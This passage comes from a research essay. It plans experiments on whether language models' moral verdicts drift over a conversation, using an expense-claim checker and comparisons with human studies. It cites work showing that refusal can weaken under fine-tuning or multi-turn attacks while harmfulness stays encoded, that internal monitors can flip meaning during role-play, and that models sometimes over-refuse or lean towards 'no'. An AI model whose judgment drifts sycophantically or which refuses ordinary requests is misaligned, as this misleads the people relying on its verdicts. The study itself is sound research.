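A different kind of internal measurement, building on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025), could separate a change in the model's verdict from a change in how bad it represents the conduct to be. The paper compared models' internal states at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful, largely regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model refused.

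The difference between the averages of two such groups gives a *direction* in the model's internal space. Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the internal states while the model processed harmless requests, a technique called *steering*, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's normal answer from no to yes, but steering along the refusal direction generally didn't, even though it makes models refuse ordinary requests.

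Later work supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models after further training on harmless material. Where refusal had weakened, the typical gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction shrank to 43% of its original size, while the gap along the harmfulness direction stayed intact. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Harmfulness was readable before that training, and the assistant versions showed a stronger internal push towards refusal.

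A model can therefore stop refusing a request while it still represents the request internally as harmful. Similarly, its verdict could soften while the internal signal stays the same. To test this, an experimenter could run the no-history, abrupt and gradual conditions on an open model and record both the verdict and the internal signal at the end of the 40% claim. If only the verdict softens, consistency or sycophancy becomes a more likely explanation than a shifted reference point. If both soften, the reference point may have shifted, or the model may have inferred that the company tolerates padding.

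Nobody seems to have done this with a fixed moral case. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tracked both signals through conversations that led towards harmful requests. Harmfulness became easier to read over the turns, perhaps because the later messages were more explicit, while the refusal-related signal was less consistent. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used internal states to identify the ethical theories a model drew on, but they did so over the steps of a single answer rather than over a conversation.

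### What could go wrong with an internal test

Zhao and colleagues' direction may not respond when a model is asked to judge someone else's padded claim, because that request is not harmful. The experimenter would have to build a new direction from acceptable and unacceptable claims.

That direction might only pick up on vocabulary, a criticism of such methods that *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) mentions. The 40% claim has the same wording in every condition, so a signal that responded only to wording would stay constant whatever happened to the model's standard, and it would look as though the model still registered the padding as wrong. Adding a flat 40% travel allowance to the policy would test for this, because it makes the claim acceptable without changing its text. A signal that tracks acceptability should then change.

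The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day", and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The internal "ethics" direction then flipped, so the model's states for ethical answers scored as unethical and vice versa.

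They then built a "factuality" direction that could withstand this trick, and replayed a conversation in which a model gradually came to describe itself as a god. The direction still flipped for questions about the conversation's subject, but stayed roughly stable for basic science. It flipped even though Gemma hadn't written the conversation. A clearly fictional story had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be representing what fits the role it is playing.

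A falling signal in the gradual expense conversation could likewise mean that the model has taken on the role of a lenient checker. The experimenter can test whether the signal still works by ending one copy of each history with a fully honest claim and another with a claim for a trip that never happened. If the signal no longer separates the two, it can't be used to assess the 40% claim. Even a working signal should be used alongside the model's verdict, not in place of it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* tested 15 models and found that, at the same rate of false alarms, internal readings detected harmful requests no better than the models' own refusals did.

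### Which explanations the results favour

Weaker attention to instructions is the least likely explanation for a shift after a few turns. That effect should grow as the conversation gets longer, but Temkit found almost no difference between five and 50 earlier judgments. Xie and Alanwar's batches always contained 25 items, but regrouping the items changed the verdicts. Sycophancy can't explain those results either, since no user expressed a view. Sycophancy could still add to the shift when one employee sends every claim.

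Reasonable inference doesn't explain all the changes in verdicts. For the science answers, Xie and Alanwar supplied a reference answer and told the models that each answer "is graded on its own". The verdicts changed anyway, even though a random batch of other students' answers contains no information about the correct standard. An expense history does contain such information, so reasonable inference remains a possible explanation in that case until someone repeats the test with a clear policy.

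The best-supported conclusion is that earlier cases and earlier verdicts both matter. This does not show that a reference point moves towards recent conduct, because the earlier cases could just as well make the target look worse by comparison, as range-frequency theory predicts. The results also don't support simple copying of earlier verdicts, because Temkit's averages probably run in the opposite direction and Jordan's experiments suggest that models may stay consistent with the reason for an answer rather than the answer itself.

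A moved reference point and an inference about what the company allows are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both make a model more lenient after padded claims. The best behavioural evidence for a moved reference point would be leniency that follows the earlier padding, persists when the policy plainly forbids padding, and is the same whether the model, a colleague or nobody judged the earlier claims.

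## Comparing models with people on the same cases

If a model's leniency passed all of those tests, its reference point would probably have moved. But none of the tests involves people, so they wouldn't show whether the drift was human-like. "Human-like" can also mean several things, and some take much more evidence to establish than others.

### Four grades of likeness

| Grade | What it requires in the expense test |
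|---|---|
| Same direction | People and the model both approve the 40% claim more often after the gradual history than after the abrupt one |
| Similar size | The gap is about as large in the model as in people |
| Same conditions | Whatever widens or narrows the gap in people, such as a clear policy or a bigger last step, does the same in the model |
| Same cause | The same process produces the gap, such as a reference point that follows recent claims |

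Models most easily match the direction of people's moral leanings, partly because they learn from human writing and pick up those leanings. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that people and models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. The size of people's leanings is harder to match. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that models broadly shared people's preferences in driving dilemmas, such as saving more lives, but tended to make more uncompromising choices.

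Size is also hard to measure, because the same push can move approval by very different amounts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fitted a curve to the yes-or-no answers of ten recent models to measure the effect of a question's wording. The same curve can describe the effect of a history:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + m)/s}}$$

Here $p$ is the approval rate, $\theta$ is how far the judge leans towards approval on a scale from −1 to 1, and $m$ is the influence of the history. The smaller $s$ is, the more abruptly the judge switches from rejecting to approving. In Huang's models, $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

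Suppose a history pushes judgments toward approval by $m = 0.1$. A judge with $\theta = -0.2$ and $s = 0.1$ goes from 12% approval to 27%. A more decisive judge, with the same $\theta$ but $s = 0.03$, goes only from 0.1% to about 3%. But if the more decisive judge starts closer to the line between disapproval and approval, at $\theta = -0.05$, approval rises from 16% to 84%. So the same push could raise approval by 15 points in people and 68 in a model. Severity ratings from both would show how far each starts from the line.

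The shopping experiments by Sun and colleagues show how a model's choices can shift in the same direction as people's but for a different reason. In their main experiment, the prompt framed a purchase as indulgent or practical, for example as a small reward or as an ordinary buy. All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was framed as indulgent, as people do. Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that people do this because an indulgent purchase makes them care more about quality and less about price. To see whether this was also true of the models, they varied price and quality separately for ten of them, using five kinds of framing. Both predicted changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and framing. Only one appeared in 62%, and in the other 12% both changes were the opposite of what the theory predicts.

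Sun and colleagues based their predictions on the theory and earlier human studies, and did not test people on the same questions. Errors in the theory could therefore explain part of the mismatch.

In the expense test, people and a model might both approve the last claim 18 points more often after the gradual history. If changing the earlier verdicts to rejections removed that gap only in the model, the two shifts would have the same direction and size but different causes.

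### Why people have to judge the same items

The penny-jar figures would be a poor basis for comparison even if the replication had succeeded, because guessing what a jar holds is very different from checking a claim against its receipts. If a model's gap on expense claims were 28 points, the same as in Study 1, the match would not be evidence that the model behaves as people do.

Some researchers reuse the original items instead. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales from earlier studies of people. This removes differences in content, but a format that is harmless for people may distort a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices. They concluded that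 earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Both people and models showed *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting, but the bias was stronger in the models.

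People and models differed more in dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one's own interests to help others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

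In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, most models leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people hardly had. The models' advice could therefore flip when the question asked about the opposite course of action. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, 404 Media gives the average difference between "yes" and "no" as 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same lean towards "no" in other models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

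This bias could easily distort a comparison of drift. If models and people are asked only "Is this claim acceptable?", a model that leans towards "no" will look stricter than people. If the earlier conversation weakened that lean, the change would look like moral drift that people don't share. Asking the question in opposite wordings helps, but Huang found that this can still miss a bias. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no difference between opposite wordings (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1). When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

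Free text may be the best format for comparing models with people, since people can also answer in a sentence. Huang described two courses of action and asked the models to state a decision in their own words. Two grading models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they never disagreed about which course a model had chosen.

Cheung and colleagues also found some evidence about the cause of models' biases when they compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. If chatbot training produces omission bias in models, its cause differs from the cause in people, even if their answers are similar. This comparison covers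 only one family of models, though.

### Matching on average and matching case by case

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how moral judgments shift in people and models. They took dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and added one detail at a time. Each detail was a benefit of breaking the rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a personal tie that turned the hostages into "your family". They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of them.

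Both the models and the people shifted towards breaking the rule. Most of the models' average shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and the people's were between 8 and 12. To see whether the same dilemmas shifted both, Sauter and Schirmer correlated each model's shifts with the people's across the 20 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that the dilemmas had the same order by size of shift for the model as for the people.

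| Added detail | Average shift in people | Average correlation, 22 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of breaking the rule | 8.3 points | 0.20 | −0.31 to 0.54 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points | 0.13 | −0.33 to 0.61 |
| Personal tie | 12.2 points | 0.18 | −0.24 to 0.47 |

The models' shifts matched people's fairly well in direction and average size, but poorly in which conditions produced them. When a dilemma included an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, the added details shifted people's judgments a lot and the models' hardly at all. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's judgments shifted moderately, while some models reversed their choice completely.

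Agreeing with people on the original dilemmas did not guarantee shifting as they did, either. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people most often, on 13 of the 20 dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only seven, but its shifts tracked people's better for two of the three details. Likewise, a model might match people in a drift test when given no history but respond quite differently from them when given one.

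The low correlations are weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than they look. Each person saw one of four versions of a dilemma, which leaves about 33 people per version. With groups that small, chance alone would make the measured shift vary by roughly 11 points from one dilemma to the next. The published effect sizes imply that it varied by 11 to 16 points in total, so chance could account for between nearly half and all of the variance. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would have had only a modest correlation with the human data. These data are also too noisy to establish that personal ties move people more than benefits do, which Sauter and Schirmer present as a contrast with the models.

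Averaging can make models' moral judgments look more like people's than they are. For *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues had five models repeatedly choose the worse of two moral violations. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the models ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. But each model had judged six sets of violations in two presentation orders, and reversing the order changed the ranking, or how it broke down, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. An average drift that matches the human one could hide the same kind of instability.

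### Running the expense test on people

Sauter and Schirmer's participants judged up to 20 dilemmas in one sitting, while the models saw each dilemma in a new conversation. In a drift test, judging several dilemmas in a row would give people a history even in the no-history condition, so each person should see either one history and one target case or the target case alone.

The next choice is how people receive the history. They could read the full transcript of six claims and verdicts, as the model does, and then judge the seventh. People and model then see the same text, but the people haven't made the earlier judgments. In a paced task, people judge each claim before they see the next, which is closer to the accountant's position. The experimenter can keep the earlier claims on the screen for half of them and remove the claims for the rest. If the gap between gradual and abrupt histories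 appears only when the claims disappear, it depends on memory or on failing to notice the change. The same gap in a model with the whole transcript in its input would need another explanation.

Giving the model only the policy and the last one or two claims imitates a memory limit. The imitation is crude, since people who forget the exact amounts may still remember that earlier claims were honest. But it shows whether the model's drift depends on the whole series or only on a small last step.

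Researchers can script a model's earlier verdicts but not a person's. The closest match is to tell both people and models that they are taking over from another checker, and show them that checker's record. Researchers can also run a second version, in which people and models give their own verdicts throughout, to test whether it matters that they made the earlier judgments themselves.

Payment is harder to match between people and models. A person who earns 4% of every claim they approve has a financial reason to approve claims, while a model told that it will earn 4% receives no money. In the main test, people should receive a fixed fee, and the model's prompt should not mention money. A bonus for following the policy would make people more careful, but it would also remind them of the policy, so the model would need the same reminder.

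A hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people. A 30% approval rate among people may mean that 30 in every hundred are sure the claim is fine and the rest are sure it isn't, while the same rate from one model means that its own answers vary. It makes sense to compare how the conversation history changes people's answers with how it changes each model's, and to report each model separately, because models from different companies can react in opposite ways.

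The number of people needed depends on the grade of likeness being tested. Detecting the invented 18-point gap between approval rates of 30% and 12%, with 80% probability, takes about 76 people per history. Showing that a model's 9-point gap is smaller than that takes about 300 per history, even if the experimenter has sampled the model enough to know its gap exactly. Comparing shifts case by case requires the most people. To reduce the chance variation in their human shifts from 11 points to 4, Sauter and Schirmer would have needed about 250 people for each version of each dilemma.

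### Models that have read the experiment

*A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced a well-known difference in people, who accept a sacrifice more readily when it doesn't involve personally pushing someone to their death. The models may have judged the cases as people do, but the scenarios came from a famous published set, so the models may instead have learned the usual answers from decades of writing about it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the patterns that occur most often in their training text.

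Huang also used established dilemmas, and argues that comparisons within one model are the least exposed to this problem because the story is equally familiar to the model in every version. This argument is weaker for drift, because a model trained on text saying that small steps lead people to accept worse conduct has learned what difference to expect between the conditions and could reproduce it.

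Disguising the material means keeping the structure of the original cases and changing everything else. Jars of pennies and auditors with a valuable client are too recognizable to use, and even padded expenses are a stock example of small dishonesty. A less familiar series of gradually worsening cases might use a laboratory's temperature log, with a technician hiding a slightly longer period outside the permitted range in each entry. The experimenter should write new items, keep them offline until the test is over, and avoid phrases such as "slippery slope". People also have to rate the new series.

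There are several ways to check whether the disguise has worked:

- At the end of a copy of the conversation, ask the model whether it resembles a known experiment and what result researchers would expect. Ask the same after the abrupt and unrelated histories, because a model may say yes to any such question.
- Give the model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the original wording.
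- Run a famous version and a disguised version on both people and models. If people drift equally in both and the model drifts only in the famous one, the model is probably recalling the result.

None of these can prove that a model doesn't know what the test is about. Sauter and Schirmer avoided the trolley problem and chose a less discussed collection of dilemmas, but the training data for all except one of their models was recent enough to include these dilemmas. A model that suspects a test might also become stricter, which can reduce drift.

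### When a shift is a mistake

Whether a model's judgments should shift is a separate question from how closely they match people's. On a strict view, the same claim under the same policy should get the same verdict. An employee shouldn't lose money because of what colleagues submitted that morning, and an auditor should be able to check the decision without reading the whole conversation. The tests by Tennant and colleagues apply this idea to irrelevant changes, such as the order of reasons.

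The argument for letting context matter is that earlier turns can contain real information, such as what the company tolerates. Fairness does not clearly favour leniency. If someone whose 40% claim is rejected complains that a colleague got 33% approved an hour earlier, that is at least as good a reason to reopen the colleague's claim as to approve the new one.

Sauter and Schirmer say that a model facing a moral dilemma could decline to answer, keep to the rules, or weigh the circumstances as people do. The last option requires someone to decide whose sensitivities the model should have. They suggest that a rule-bound model might suit a legal system, while one more responsive to circumstances might suit a personal assistant. An expense checker with a written policy is more like the legal system.

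| What the history contains | What should happen to the verdict on the 40% claim |
|---|---|
| Padded claims from other employees that the model itself approved, under a policy of paying only what the receipts show | No change |
| The same claims in a different order | No change |
| Padded claims that a finance manager approved, with no written policy | Some leniency is reasonable |
| Steadily rising claims from the same employee | Closer scrutiny is reasonable |
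| A notice that the company now pays a flat 40% allowance | Approval |

The strict view and the contextual view disagree mainly about the third and fourth rows. Both treat a difference between the gradual and shuffled histories as an error if the claims come from different employees and their order carries no information. Wasson and colleagues similarly call it undesirable for a moral ranking to change with the order of presentation, but they leave experts to decide whether the ranking should change with the severity of the cases. Order can be informative, though. For example, if the most recent approvals are the most generous, the company may have relaxed its rules.

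The fact that people make the same error would not excuse it in an expense checker. A model can also judge badly without drifting. For example, a model that rejected every claim above the receipts would pass any test of invariance, but it would keep rejecting 40% claims after the company announced the allowance. A drift test should therefore include at least one history with a relevant new fact and check that the verdict changes when it should.
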